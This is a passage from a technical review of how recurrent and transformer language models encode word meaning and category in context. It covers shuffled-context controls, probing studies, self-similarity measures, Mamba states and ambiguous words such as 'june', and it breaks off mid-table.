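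Later work treats averaging and context as separate choices. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, computed vectors for 5,000 nouns in eight transformer language models. One set consisted of averages over 50 sentences per noun:

$$e(w) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h(w, c_i(w))$$

Here $h(w, c)$ is the model's hidden state for $w$ in the text $c$, and $c_i(w)$ is the $i$-th sentence. Another set of vectors came from a single fixed question, "What is the meaning of the word", followed by the noun. These models read from left to right, so every noun has the same words before it, and the vectors can differ only because of the nouns. This gives each noun a context without any need for averaging. One could apply the same method to an SRN trained on speech to children by putting *look at the* before every probe word.

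### Input unlike the training input

Changing the context only at test also means that the network may not process the new input normally. *Order matters* shares this design with *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), which deliberately did not train its LSTM on the altered contexts because the aim was to find out how much context a normally trained network uses.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, point out that testing a model on altered context mixes two effects. The model may do worse because the altered context contains less information, or because its training included no such input. They therefore trained a new model on each kind of altered context. Removing words causes the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that inputs with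 words removed were much less out-of-distribution for models trained on such inputs.

In the SRNs, the cost of unfamiliar input would affect the 5.0 points and the 0.1 or 3.0 points differently. Let $a$ be the true benefit of word order and $p$ the true benefit of having the context words there. Let $d_s$ be the points a network loses because shuffled input is unfamiliar, and $d_n$ the points it loses because lone words are. If these effects simply add up, the measured differences are

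$$\text{ordered} - \text{shuffled} = a + d_s$$

$$\text{shuffled} - \text{none} = p - d_s + d_n$$

If shuffled input lowered the score by 2 points for reasons other than the lost order, and lone words had no such penalty, order would add 3.0 points instead of 5.0. The presence of the context words would then add 2.1 points after age-ordered training and 5.0 after random-order training. If instead lone words had a 3-point penalty and shuffled input had none, the presence of the context words would change the score by −2.9 and 0 points, respectively. The experiment doesn't measure either penalty, so it cannot show how much of the benefit of context comes from order.

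The training windows overlap, so almost every occurrence of *dog* is the first word of some window. If each window starts from the same state as the test, the network regularly passes through $F(\textit{dog})$, the state after *dog* alone, during training. But it makes its prediction only after the seventh word, so training can adjust this state only through its effect six words later. In an SRN, the error signal has often faded by the time it gets back to the first word.

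The input weights for *dog* are therefore mainly adjusted to work together with a state that already contains other words. Suppose that the preceding words usually contribute −3 to a hidden unit, while the input weight to that unit is 2 for *dog* and 4 for *spoon*. These are the unit's values with and without the usual contribution from context:

| | *dog* | *spoon* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
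| After other words | σ(−1) = 0.27 | σ(1) = 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Alone | σ(2) = 0.88 | σ(4) = 0.98 | 0.10 |

The weights are the same in both rows, but when the words appear alone, the unit is close to its maximum for both, so most of the difference disappears. A low score for lone words can therefore underestimate what their weights contain. One could check this by starting the network from its average hidden state instead of zero, which would restore the usual −3 without adding information about the particular noun.

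### A different word next to the noun

Shuffling removes grammatical order and also changes which word comes directly before the noun. In *did you see it? the dog*, *the* comes directly before *dog*. After shuffling, it is next to *dog* only one time in six, and on average it is 3.5 places away. Recent words usually affect a recurrent state more than earlier ones, so this change alone could lower the score.

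The small-weight approximation shows what remains. With ordered context, it has a separate list of word frequencies, $p_w^{(k)}$, for each place $k$ before the noun. Shuffling gives all six places the same list, so apart from scaling and a constant the average state becomes

$$W_x e_w + \sum_{k=1}^{6} W_h^k W_x\, q_w \qquad q_w = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} p_w^{(k)}$$

Suppose that *the* comes directly before *dog* 60% of the time and fills each of the five earlier places 5% of the time, and that for *milk* the figures are 20% and 13%. With ordered context, *the* helps to distinguish the two nouns because it is three times as common directly before *dog* as directly before *milk*. With shuffled context, it no longer helps, because it fills every place about 14% of the time for both nouns.

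Shuffling should remove this kind of information, because it depends on word order. But it concerns a single neighbouring word, so the network could use it without representing the structure of the sentence. The 5.0 points could come largely from articles, adjectives and other words directly before the noun.

Shuffling also mixes words from different utterances. The first four words in the example belong to a question that ended before *the dog*. With ordered context, a network can learn to give less weight to words before a question mark. Shuffling can put the question mark anywhere, including directly before the noun, so it no longer separates the utterances.

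### Conditions that would separate the explanations

Most of the missing tests need no new training:

| Extra test | Input for each probe word | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Single occurrences | One ordered window, with the scores averaged over many draws | The benefit of averaging hidden states |
| Shared contexts | The same large set of windows before every probe word | What the noun contributes when it is not alone |
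| Fixed neighbour | The nearest word in place, the other five shuffled | The role of the word next to the noun |
| Whole groups moved | Two groups of three words, in either order | The role of order within short phrases |
| Average starting state | The noun alone, after the network's average state | The cost of starting from zero |

The shared-context test is probably the most useful. For a set of $M$ contexts $d_1, \dots, d_M$, it gives the vector

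$$v_w^{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} F(d_{j,1}, \dots, d_{j,6}, w)$$

Every noun appears in the same contexts, so the contexts give no information about its category. As with ordered context, each vector is an average of states from seven-word inputs. A higher score than for lone words would suggest that presenting words alone or using a single state lowers the score. A lower score than for ordered context would show how much a noun's own contexts contribute, except that some shared contexts will not fit the noun, which could also lower the score. For example, *She ate the* is a normal context for *apple* but an odd one for *truck*.

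*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) either replaced or shuffled the context given to an LSTM, then measured how long each change affected each unit. For most units the two effects lasted about equally long, which suggests that these units depend mainly on which words are present. A smaller group of units, almost all with long memories, was affected for longer when the context was another coherent passage than when it was a shuffled one.

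*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes how to reduce the mismatch by drawing the replacement from inputs that fit the part left in place. For *the dog*, an experimenter could keep *the* and take the five earlier words from another sentence that contains *the dog*. The input would then look more natural, but the replacement would again carry information about dogs. The method is therefore good for testing whether the words have to come from the same sentence, but poor for testing what the noun contributes by itself.

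The grouped shuffle comes from O'Connor and Andreas, who moved groups of three words while keeping the order within each group. In another test, they shuffled words only within the groups. Following their main recommendation would require training new networks on shuffled windows and single words. This would make the test input familiar, but it would also change the input weights, so the new networks would not show exactly what the original ones had learned. Testing both the original and new networks would be better than testing only one set.

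Each of these tests also needs the untrained networks as a baseline. The benefit of order would then be the gain from training with ordered context minus the gain from training with shuffled context.

### Why training order affected only lone words

Age-ordered training improved the lone-word score by 2.9 points and left the other final scores unchanged. It did not improve prediction, as both groups ended with an average cross-entropy of 4.0 (a perplexity of about 55). The reported standard deviation is oddly large for the random-order networks, at 1.2 compared with 0.2 for the age-ordered networks, but the two learning curves almost coincide. The two groups thus seem to have learned to predict words about equally well, while storing different amounts of category information in the weights of the nouns themselves.

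The difference in lone-word scores between age-ordered and random-order training is unlikely to be due to chance. With five networks per group, the standard deviations were 0.59 points after age-ordered training and 1.01 after random-order training, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 4.2 points for the difference. The 0.1-point difference between shuffled context and no context could be due to chance, because the average lone-word score of the age-ordered networks is uncertain by about 0.7 points in either direction.

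Huebner and Willits support the result with a three-way interaction, F(10, 40) = 4.89, p < .001, meaning that the effect of training order depended on both the test and the stage of training. They describe ten separate networks, for which the second number in brackets should be 80, but 40 fits an analysis that treats the networks as five matched pairs. A more important problem is probably that all five random-order networks received the same random order. They trained on each block for 20 passes and never saw it again, so the blocks that happened to come last could have had a lasting influence on all five.

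The effect has since appeared in other comparisons, so an unlucky random order is not enough to explain it. In *Experiencing language in the order that children do*, Huebner (2019) found that age-ordered training gave better semantic categories than training in the reverse order. In 2020, Huebner and Willits again found an advantage for semantic categories, but not for syntactic ones.

Full stops are especially frequent in speech to the youngest children, because the utterances are short. When Huebner and Willits removed the punctuation at the ends of utterances and trained new networks, the age-order advantage for lone words disappeared. They suggest that early exposure to clear boundaries helps the network learn which parts of the context are informative about a word. They cite a consistent finding by Mintz and colleagues that contexts that do not cross phrase boundaries are more useful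 for learning word categories.

Utterance boundaries might also make isolated words more familiar to the network. A network trained on many short utterances may learn to ignore most of what came before a full stop, and speech to very young children contains single-noun utterances such as *doggie*. The age-ordered networks might then respond better to a word without context, even if their weights contained no more category information. Comparing the raw input weights of the two groups would test this, as would presenting every noun after a full stop.

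The abstract of *Order matters* in the 2018 conference proceedings, which lists Huebner as the only author, gives a different explanation and does not mention punctuation. It attributes the effect to the higher density of nouns in speech to younger children, combined with the entrenchment of weights, which makes it hard for later training to change what the network learned first. The abstract compares this to second-language learning, where the first language may leave fewer neural resources for the second. Under this explanation, nouns would have an advantage if the noun-rich speech came first but not if it came last.

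Huebner and Willits (2020) provide some evidence for the first part of this account. In *Distributional Information in Speech to Children*, they found that context distinguishes nouns from other words more reliably in speech to younger children than in speech to older ones. But all 563 probe words are nouns, and learning that *dog* and *apple* are both nouns does not separate animals from fruit. The account still needs a step from learning nouns better in general to learning their categories better.

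The punctuation result is also hard to explain by noun density alone. Suppose early utterances have three words, including one noun, and later utterances have eight words, including two nouns. With one full stop per utterance, nouns make up 25% of the early items and 22% of the later ones. Without full stops, the shares are 33% and 25%. Removing punctuation therefore widens the gap in noun density, so if density were the only cause, the age-order advantage should have grown, but it disappeared. Noun density could still contribute if the network needs the boundaries to learn from the nouns, in which case the two explanations would be compatible.

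In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found that the order of utterances within a conversation affected the results of larger language models, but overall age order did not. This agrees with the SRNs' equal cross-entropy, but leaves open whether age order would affect the vectors of single nouns. In *Supporting word learning with language-internal distributional statistics*, Huebner (2022) traced the age-order effect in SRNs to how much of a noun's category information the network stores with the noun rather than with the neighbouring words.

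## How a hidden state combines a word with the words before it

After *she fed the dog*, the hidden state of an SRN contains information about *dog*, traces of *she fed the*, and a prediction of the next word. These overlap, because the output layer computes the prediction from the whole state. Almost any change in the state changes the prediction, so an SRN can't keep a trace of *she* for later without slightly changing its current prediction. An LSTM can, because it can store the trace in its memory cell and use its output gate to keep it out of the hidden state.

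### Traces of earlier words

To measure the trace of an earlier word, one can remove it from the sentence and see how far the final state moves. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, call this distance the omission score:

$$\text{omission}(i, S) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{end}}(S),\ h_{\text{end}}(S_{\setminus i})\big)$$

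Here $h_{\text{end}}(S)$ is the state at the end of sentence $S$, and $S_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence without its $i$-th word. The score for *black* in *the black dog is running* is the distance between the final states for that sentence and for *the dog is running*.

A word's effect on the final hidden state can be scored by removing the word and measuring how far the state moves. This score was compared in two GRUs that read the same image captions and shared their word vectors. One predicted the next word and the other predicted the image. In the image network, removing a noun moved the final state a long way, while removing a function word or a verb usually moved it little. In the next-word network, the scores were more even, and articles, prepositions and particles had relatively more effect. What a state keeps of the earlier words therefore depends on what the network has to predict.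 However, removing a word can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, which may account for part of the movement.

How long a trace lasts depends on its direction in the state space. Near a point where the state hardly changes without new input, a small displacement along an eigenvector of the recurrent dynamics shrinks by a constant factor $|\lambda|$ with every word. Its decay time in words is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\big|\ln|\lambda|\big|}$$

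If the hidden state's component in some direction is multiplied by 0.7 at each word, its decay time is 2.8 words. A factor of 0.99 gives about 100 words. In *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) calculated these times for gated networks that sorted news articles into three topics. Components in almost all directions decayed within a few words, and only two lasted about as long as an article. In these two directions the networks kept a running total of the evidence for each topic relative to the others, so *football* pushed the state towards "Sports" wherever it occurred. Two directions are enough for three topics because the classification depends only on this relative evidence.

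A network that predicts words could keep track of the topic of a conversation in the same way. Talk about a meal would then shift the hidden states for *apple* and *spoon* in the same direction, although the words belong to different categories. Huebner and Willits found such a direction in their SRN, with words for eating at one end, but they did not measure how long shifts along it last.

### The word itself and its meaning in context

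Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, measured how much information an LSTM's states contain about a word's general meaning and about its meaning in a particular sentence. They used 150 million words of text from Wikipedia, the British National Corpus and web pages. The network had two stacks of three LSTM layers, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. To predict a word, it combined the top state of the left-to-right stack at the previous word with the top state of the right-to-left stack at the next word.

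This design gives two sets of states for every word. The *current* states come from both stacks after they have read the word, and the *predictive* states come from one step earlier in each stack, before either has read it.

Aina and colleagues used the word's input vector, which is the same in every sentence, as the target for its general meaning. As the target for its meaning in context, they averaged the input vectors of substitutes that people had proposed for the word in that specific passage. People replaced *show* with *program* or *series* in a sentence about cooking on television, but with *exhibition* or *conference* in one about a trade event in Dubai. A third target averaged the vectors of the substitutes and the word itself.

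They then fitted a trained probe for each target and each layer, using about 4,700 examples, and tested it on about 1,300 others. The scores are average cosines between the predicted and the correct vector:

| Input to the trained probe | Word's own vector | Substitutes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, layer 1 | .84 | .61 | .71 |
| Current state, layer 2 | .74 | .60 | .69 |
| Current state, layer 3 | .64 | .58 | .65 |
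| Predictive state, layer 1 | .25 | .36 | .38 |
| Predictive state, layer 2 | .27 | .39 | .41 |
| Predictive state, layer 3 | .29 | .41 | .43 |

Once the network has read the word, the word's own vector is easier to recover than the substitutes. The score for the word's own vector drops by .20 between the first layer and the third, while the score for the substitutes drops by .03. In the states that have not yet received the word, the substitutes are easier to recover than the word's own vector, and scores rise towards the output.

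Aina and colleagues say the reversal occurs because a language model has to take in one word and predict another. The lower layers do more to process the input word, and the upper layers do more to predict the other. They add that context usually reveals only some aspects of the coming word. For instance, the context may require a noun, while the input vector for *show* also covers its uses as a verb.

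The network often kept a word's usual meaning when the context called for another. In a passage where *company* meant companionship, the vector predicted for the substitutes was closest to *firm* and *corporation*. For *studio* in the sense of a film company, the closest words were *room* and *gallery*. The network did better with *share*, where the choice was between a noun and a verb. Across all examples, the substitutes were easier to recover when they were close to the word's own vector, with a correlation of .62 in the first layer.

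The missing comparison is a probe trained on the input vector alone. Such a probe could learn which substitutes people usually give for *show*, and would probably score above .45, the cosine between a word's own vector and its substitutes without any training. Context therefore probably doesn't account for the whole rise from .45 to .61. The predictive states are better evidence for the effect of context, because their .41 has to come from the surrounding words and whatever the probe learned about substitutes in general.

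*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that the decline across layers is interrupted in current transformers, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The current word was hardest to identify in the middle layers, then became somewhat easier to identify in later layers, and then harder again near the output. The middle layers also did relatively poorly on several tasks that depend on the meaning of a sentence, so a state can lose information about the word without gaining information about the sentence's meaning.

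An SRN has only one hidden layer, which has to both take in the current word and predict the next, so its states probably combine the information that Aina and colleagues found in separate layers.

### Words that come later

The right-to-left stack gave Aina and colleagues' network access to the words after the target. A left-to-right network has no such access. If it reads *the bat flew away* and *the bat broke*, its state after *bat* is exactly the same both times:

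$$h_t = F(w_1, \dots, w_t;\ \theta)$$

The following word $w_{t+1}$ does not appear in this formula. It appears only in the training step, which changes the weights $\theta$ to make that word more probable:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid h_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Having once seen *flew* after *bat*, the network will produce a slightly different state the next time it reads *bat*, whatever comes next. All the influence of following words on a noun's category is of this kind, built up over the training corpus and fixed by the time of the test.

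Whether a word is easier to predict from the word before it or the word after it can depend on the language. Suppose *red* comes before a noun 100 times, *ball* comes after an adjective 20 times, and *red ball* occurs 10 times. The forward probability of *ball* given *red* is then .10, but the backward probability of *red* given *ball* is .50. In *Retrodiction as Delayed Recurrence*, Alhama, Zermiani and Khaliq found this asymmetry in English speech to children, where descriptive adjectives come before the noun. In Italian, where they mostly come after it, forward probabilities were more reliable. Yet parents' reports showed no significant difference between the ages at which children learn adjectives and nouns in either language.

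The researchers trained SRNs on about 42,000 sentences of each language and measured how uncertain their predictions were after the first word of each pair. They also tested a network that reads in both directions and a *delayed* network, which processes one more word before the error from a prediction adjusts the weights.

| Word pairs | SRN | Both directions | Delayed by one word |
|---|---|---|---|
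| English, adjective–noun | 3.33 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Italian, noun–adjective | 3.01 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The numbers are entropies. If they were computed with natural logarithms, as is common, the SRN's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 28 equally likely words in English and 20 in Italian. This difference supports the claim that a forward-predicting network is at a disadvantage with English adjectives.

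The other two columns are less convincing as a model of the child. An entropy of 0.24 corresponds to a choice among 1.3 words, and nobody can predict the noun after *red* that confidently. The network had probably already received the noun when it made its "prediction". If so, the result shows that a state can include a later word when the output is delayed until that word arrives, but it is little evidence of how well the network learned the backward dependency.

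Because a recurrent network reads words in order, its state for *ball* in *the red ball* can include *red*. If Huebner and Willits's experiments were run on Italian, most descriptive adjectives would come after the noun, too late to enter its state.

### When one word changes the effect of the next

An earlier word affects the hidden state directly, and it can also change the effect of the next word, as *not* does with *good*. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) examines how this works in networks that classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

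Their main example is a GRU that stored its running verdict as a position along a line in the state space. *Awesome* moved the state one way along the line and *awful* the other way. *Not* and *extremely* instead pushed it off the line, into regions where the following word had a different effect. To a good approximation, the change in a word's effect on the verdict is

$$\Delta = w^\top \left( J(h_{\text{mod}}) - J(h^*) \right) x$$

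Here $x$ is the one-hot vector of the word, $w$ contains the weights that convert the state into a prediction, and $J(h)$ is the sensitivity of the next state to the input when the current state is $h$. The state on the line is $h^*$, and $h_{\text{mod}}$ is the state just after the modifier. For a neutral word such as *the*, $\Delta$ was close to zero. After *extremely*, positive words became more positive and negative words more negative, while *not* had the opposite effect.

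The state returned to the line over the next five to ten words. Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the modifiers, with average decay times of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Removing these directions from the state after every word disrupted how the network handled modifiers but left the running total intact, so the network used them.

A *bag-of-words* model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, classified 93.57% of the reviews correctly, while the GRU classified 95.84% correctly. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added to the simpler model a list of modifiers whose influence on later words fades with distance, and weighted the beginning and end of a review differently. These changes raised its accuracy to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap with the GRU.

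The network learned a starting state well away from the line, where it amplified the first words of a review much as *extremely* would. A word may therefore affect a network differently when it comes first than when it comes later.

A simple recurrent network scored only 92.96%, less than the bag-of-words model. *Awesome* had nearly the same effect whether or not *not* came before it, and shuffling the words made no difference. This raises the question of whether an SRN can represent such effects at all, since it adds the word's input weights to whatever the previous state contributes. If a unit receives $c$ from the context and $a$ from the word, the word changes the unit by

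$$f(c + a) - f(c)$$

Context can alter the size of this change, because $f$ flattens out at both ends. It can't alter the sign, because $f$ always rises. Two units together can get around this limit. Suppose that *good* adds 1 to the input of units A and B, that $f$ is tanh, and that the verdict is A minus B:

| Context | Input from context to A and B | Effect of *good* on A | Effect of *good* on B | Effect on the verdict |
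|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 and 2 | +.76 | +.03 | +.73 |
| After *not* | 2 and 0 | +.03 | +.76 | −.73 |

An SRN can therefore reverse the effect of a word, but only if its weights saturate the right unit at the right moment. This reversal is probably easier to learn in a gated network, where the previous state helps set gates that multiply the new material.

The same mechanism could let *hot* change what *dog* contributes to a state. But the networks in this study learned to classify whole reviews, a task for which modifiers like *not* are unusually important, so the results don't establish how strong such effects on nouns would be in a network that predicts words.

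### How much context adds

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, compared contextual vectors with context-free ones from the same models on a range of linguistic tasks. For ELMo, the context-free vectors came from the layer below the LSTMs. They trained a new classifier on these vectors, so unlike the no-context test, this baseline does not require a network to process a word on its own, which is an unfamiliar input. The scores are F1, and the last column gives the share of the baseline's errors that context removed.

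| Task | Without context | With context | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69% |
| Core roles (who did what to whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 72% |
| Other roles (purpose, cause and so on) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 36% |
| Type of named entity | 92.0 | 95.6 | 44% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 35% |
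| Properties of participants, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 24% |
| Semantic relation, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 50% |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and less with meaning. The table broadly supports this. Semantic relations are the main exception, but many of them are easy to spot from a single word such as *caused*, and a classifier that also received an unordered list of the words in the sentence achieved over 70% of ELMo's gain.

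Identifying the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organisation, is the closest of these tasks to identifying the category of a noun. Context added only 3.6 points, because the name alone was nearly always enough. The baseline may be high partly because some names occurred in both the training and the test data, so it does not show that a classifier could identify the type of an unfamiliar name without context.

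In one further control, ELMo with random weights above its lowest layer did better than the context-free vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement. In another, a classifier that received the context-free vectors of the word and one neighbour on each side closed 72% of the gap to the full ELMo. With two neighbours on each side, it closed 79%. On average, then, most of the useful context was right next to the word, though distant words mattered more for the more semantic tasks. ELMo reads in both directions, whereas the state of an SRN would have only the neighbours before the word.

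### How far the vectors of one word differ

A more direct way to assess the influence of context is to collect many vectors of the same word and compare them. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, did so for ELMo and two transformers, BERT and GPT-2. The *self-similarity* of a word is the average cosine between its vectors in $n$ different contexts:

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \ne j} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

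Self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts, is 1 if context makes no difference. The vectors cluster around a few directions, which inflates every cosine, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words from this measure.

Self-similarity fell from layer to layer in all three models. It was lowest for words such as *the*, *of* and *to*, which have few distinct meanings but occur in many kinds of sentences. Self-similarity therefore seems to depend more on the variety of a word's contexts than on its ambiguity. In ELMo's upper layers, the words of one sentence grew more similar to each other, which did not happen in the transformers. If an SRN behaves like ELMo in this respect, its states for *dog* and *leash* in one sentence will be more alike than their categories alone would make them.

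The paper's best-known result is that a static vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, on average. This is hard to reconcile with the cosine of .64 or more at which Aina and colleagues recovered a word's own vector from every layer of an LSTM. The measure is the share of the first principal component, $\sigma_1^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of the word's vectors. If $n$ vectors have equal lengths and an average cosine of $c$, this share can't be less than $c$:

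$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ \ge\ \frac{1 + (n-1)c}{n} \ \ge\ c$$

In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, the vectors of random words had an average cosine similarity of about .6, and vectors of the same word were even more similar. The share before any correction should therefore have been at least 60%, but Ethayarajh gives about 30%, probably because the calculation counted only variation around the word's mean.

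For example, a word might have four vectors: (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1). Their mean, (3, 0, 0), is a good static vector, and its direction accounts for 90% of their total squared length. But it accounts for none of the variation around the mean, because the first number is always 3. So a static vector can account for less than 5% of the variation even when the vectors have most of their content in common.

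Ethayarajh's own benchmark results support this. Ethayarajh used the first principal component of each word's vectors from ELMo's first layer as a static vector for that word. These static vectors scored .410 and .308 on two tests of sorting concepts into categories, while GloVe, a standard method for static vectors, scored .390 and .308. The shared component of a word's contextual vectors thus contains about as much category information as an ordinary static vector.

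Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, provide a more informative breakdown for six transformers. They chose words that can be nouns or verbs, such as *walk*, and nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. They then split the average vector of word $i$ in grammatical class $c$ into four parts:

$$M_{ic} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is what the word has in common across classes, $\beta_c$ is what the class has in common across words, and the interaction $\gamma_{ic}$ is what is specific to a word in a given class, such as *walk* as a verb. The word accounted for 19–38% of the variation among individual occurrences, the class for 1–3%, the interaction for 2–8%, and the particular context for the remaining 56–72%.

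Context is the largest source of variation, but the word itself matters much more than "less than 5%" suggests. Grammatical class accounts for only a few percent of the variation, even though a model can hardly do without the difference between nouns and verbs. A semantic category could be just as important and account for an equally small share.

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had only additive effects. Linear networks learned no interaction between the two, because they can only add effects. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer showed a small but reliable interaction in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. Squashing functions and gates can therefore mix a word with its context in ways that the language does not require.

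### Newer recurrent networks

Recurrent language models have returned since 2023 in architectures such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. Mamba keeps a state of fixed size and updates it without a squashing function:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t z_t$$

Here $z_t$ represents the current word after a filter has mixed in the words just before it. The matrices $\bar{A}_t$ and $\bar{B}_t$ depend on the input, so the current word helps determine how much of the past the state keeps. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

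$$h_t = \bar{B}_t z_t + \bar{A}_t \bar{B}_{t-1} z_{t-1} + \bar{A}_t \bar{A}_{t-1} \bar{B}_{t-2} z_{t-2} + \dots$$

This has the same form as the approximation for an SRN with small weights, but here it is exact.

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the earlier text such a state contains by training a second Mamba model to reconstruct the text from it. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap with the original was 98.6 out of 100 for sequences of 4 tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. They report that tokens at the beginning of a sequence were lost up to six times as often as those at the end, although the caption of their plot states the reverse. Numbers were lost most often, with about half of them missing from the longest reconstructions. The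 scores may overstate what the state contains for predictable words, because the second model can fill gaps with plausible English.

*Lost in State Space* (2026) examined a model of the same size with simple classifiers and found that they got nothing useful from the raw final state. On sentence tasks, they always predicted the most common label. The contrast with Hossain and colleagues' results suggests that a large decoder can recover information from this state that a small classifier cannot.

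No 2025 or 2026 study of these models appears to test whether states for nouns group by semantic category. The closest is *Density Field State Space Models* (Shinde, 2026), which ran 445 factual prompts from 19 fields of knowledge through a compressed version of Mamba-2. In an early layer, the states for prompts about currencies were clearly more similar to each other than to those for other prompts. But the currency prompts also shared their wording, which can itself make states similar, and prompts about physics or medicine, whose wording varied, hardly grouped. Shinde concludes that the early groups reflect sentence templates rather than meaning.

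Other work is less directly related to this question. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) suggests that Mamba saves space by merging its features for web addresses, timestamps and hyphens while keeping semantic features separate, but the evidence for this is one pair of matching features. *Exploring RWKV for Sentence Embeddings* (2025) compares whole sentences. There seems to be no comparable study of xLSTM.

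Repeating Huebner and Willits's test on Mamba would be simple, but their scoring procedure would need to change. In *Lost in State Space*, the average cosine between sentence vectors was .9999, with a standard deviation of .00004. If noun vectors were as close together, nearly every similarity would lie between .999 and 1. A search over thresholds in steps of .001 would then find a balanced accuracy of about 50%, however well the model had grouped the nouns. Subtracting the mean vector first would probably avoid this.

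## When context changes the category a word seems to belong to

Most of the variation that context causes in a word's vectors leaves its category alone. The clearest exceptions are words with two meanings, and Huebner and Willits give an example from their 2018 SRN. They drew a heat map for *helicopter* and another for *june*, with one row for the hidden state at each occurrence and similar rows placed together. The 175 rows for *helicopter* differ slightly but look much alike, as expected for a word with one meaning in speech to children. The rows for *june* include groups that look quite different from the rest, because *june* is both a month and a name. (Huebner and Willits had replaced proper names with placeholders, but evidently missed some uses of *June*.)

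The split must come from the preceding words. An untrained network might also show some of it, so the heat map alone doesn't prove that the SRN learned two meanings. A better test would be whether the network predicts different words after the two groups. Some occurrences will still be ambiguous, because the words that would settle the meaning come after *june*.

### Averages that fit no category

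The category scores in the 2018 study use one average per word, which causes trouble for a word like *june*. Suppose a network has four hidden units. All the other months have the state (1, −1, 0, 0), all names have (0, 0, 1, −1), and *party* has (0.6, −0.6, 0.4, −0.4). *June* has the month state in half of its occurrences and the name state in the other half, so its average is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The correlations are:

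| Vector for *june* | With months | With names | With *party* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month occurrences | 1 | 0 | .83 |
| Name occurrences | 0 | 1 | .55 |
| Average of all | .71 | .71 | .98 |

The average over all occurrences of *june* is closest to *party*, although no single occurrence is closer to *party* than to its own category. If 80% of the occurrences were names, the average would correlate at .97 with names and .24 with months. The apparent category of an averaged word therefore depends on how often each meaning occurs in the corpus.

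A misplaced word also lowers the scores of the other words in its category. The months category has 13 words, so each forms 12 same-category pairs. If *june* falls below the threshold with all the others, each of them loses one of its 12 possible hits, or about 4 points of balanced accuracy. The human raters could not prevent this because they judged words, not individual occurrences. Huebner and Willits also accepted any word that could be a noun, even one that appears mostly as a verb in the corpus, such as *jump*.

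One remedy is to cluster a word's occurrences before averaging and keep one vector per cluster. In the example, two clusters would recover the month and name states exactly. A set of static vectors can likewise include a separate vector for each sense of a word, as *DeConf* does. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses *DeConf* as a baseline for vectors from the language model Llama 3 70B in predicting human similarity ratings.

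Clustering requires deciding how many senses a word has, and the clusters may not correspond to senses. In Elman's network, the states for *boy* split by position in the sentence, although the meaning was the same. An algorithm set to find two clusters will find two even for a word with one sense, such as *helicopter*. One could keep a split only if the clusters have different nearest neighbours, such as months for one and names for the other.

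### The same meaning in a different context

People also regroup words whose meaning has not changed. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". He found that these are much less established in memory than common categories such as fruit and furniture. They also don't follow the way properties normally occur together in the world. A lamp, a bicycle and a box of records can all belong to the garage-sale category, but their names share few of the sentence patterns that would lead a network to group them. A fixed list of 29 categories cannot show whether a network represents such groups.

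*LECAT* (2026) distinguishes two abilities that such a list mixes together. The first is applying knowledge about a category to new members when the context is irrelevant, and the second is applying that knowledge in a way that reflects the context. According to the paper, how language models acquire either ability is underexplored.

Context can also affect how similar two things seem. Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a bear and a bull, which are similar as large animals but opposites in a discussion of financial markets. They reasoned that vectors trained on all kinds of text mix such contexts together, and that vectors trained on text from one domain should match human judgments better.

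To test this, they trained skip-gram on Wikipedia articles about nature and, separately, on articles about transport. Online participants rated the similarity of every pair among ten animals or ten vehicles, which gave 45 pairs for each group. These are the correlations between the models' similarities and the average ratings:

| Training text | Words | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
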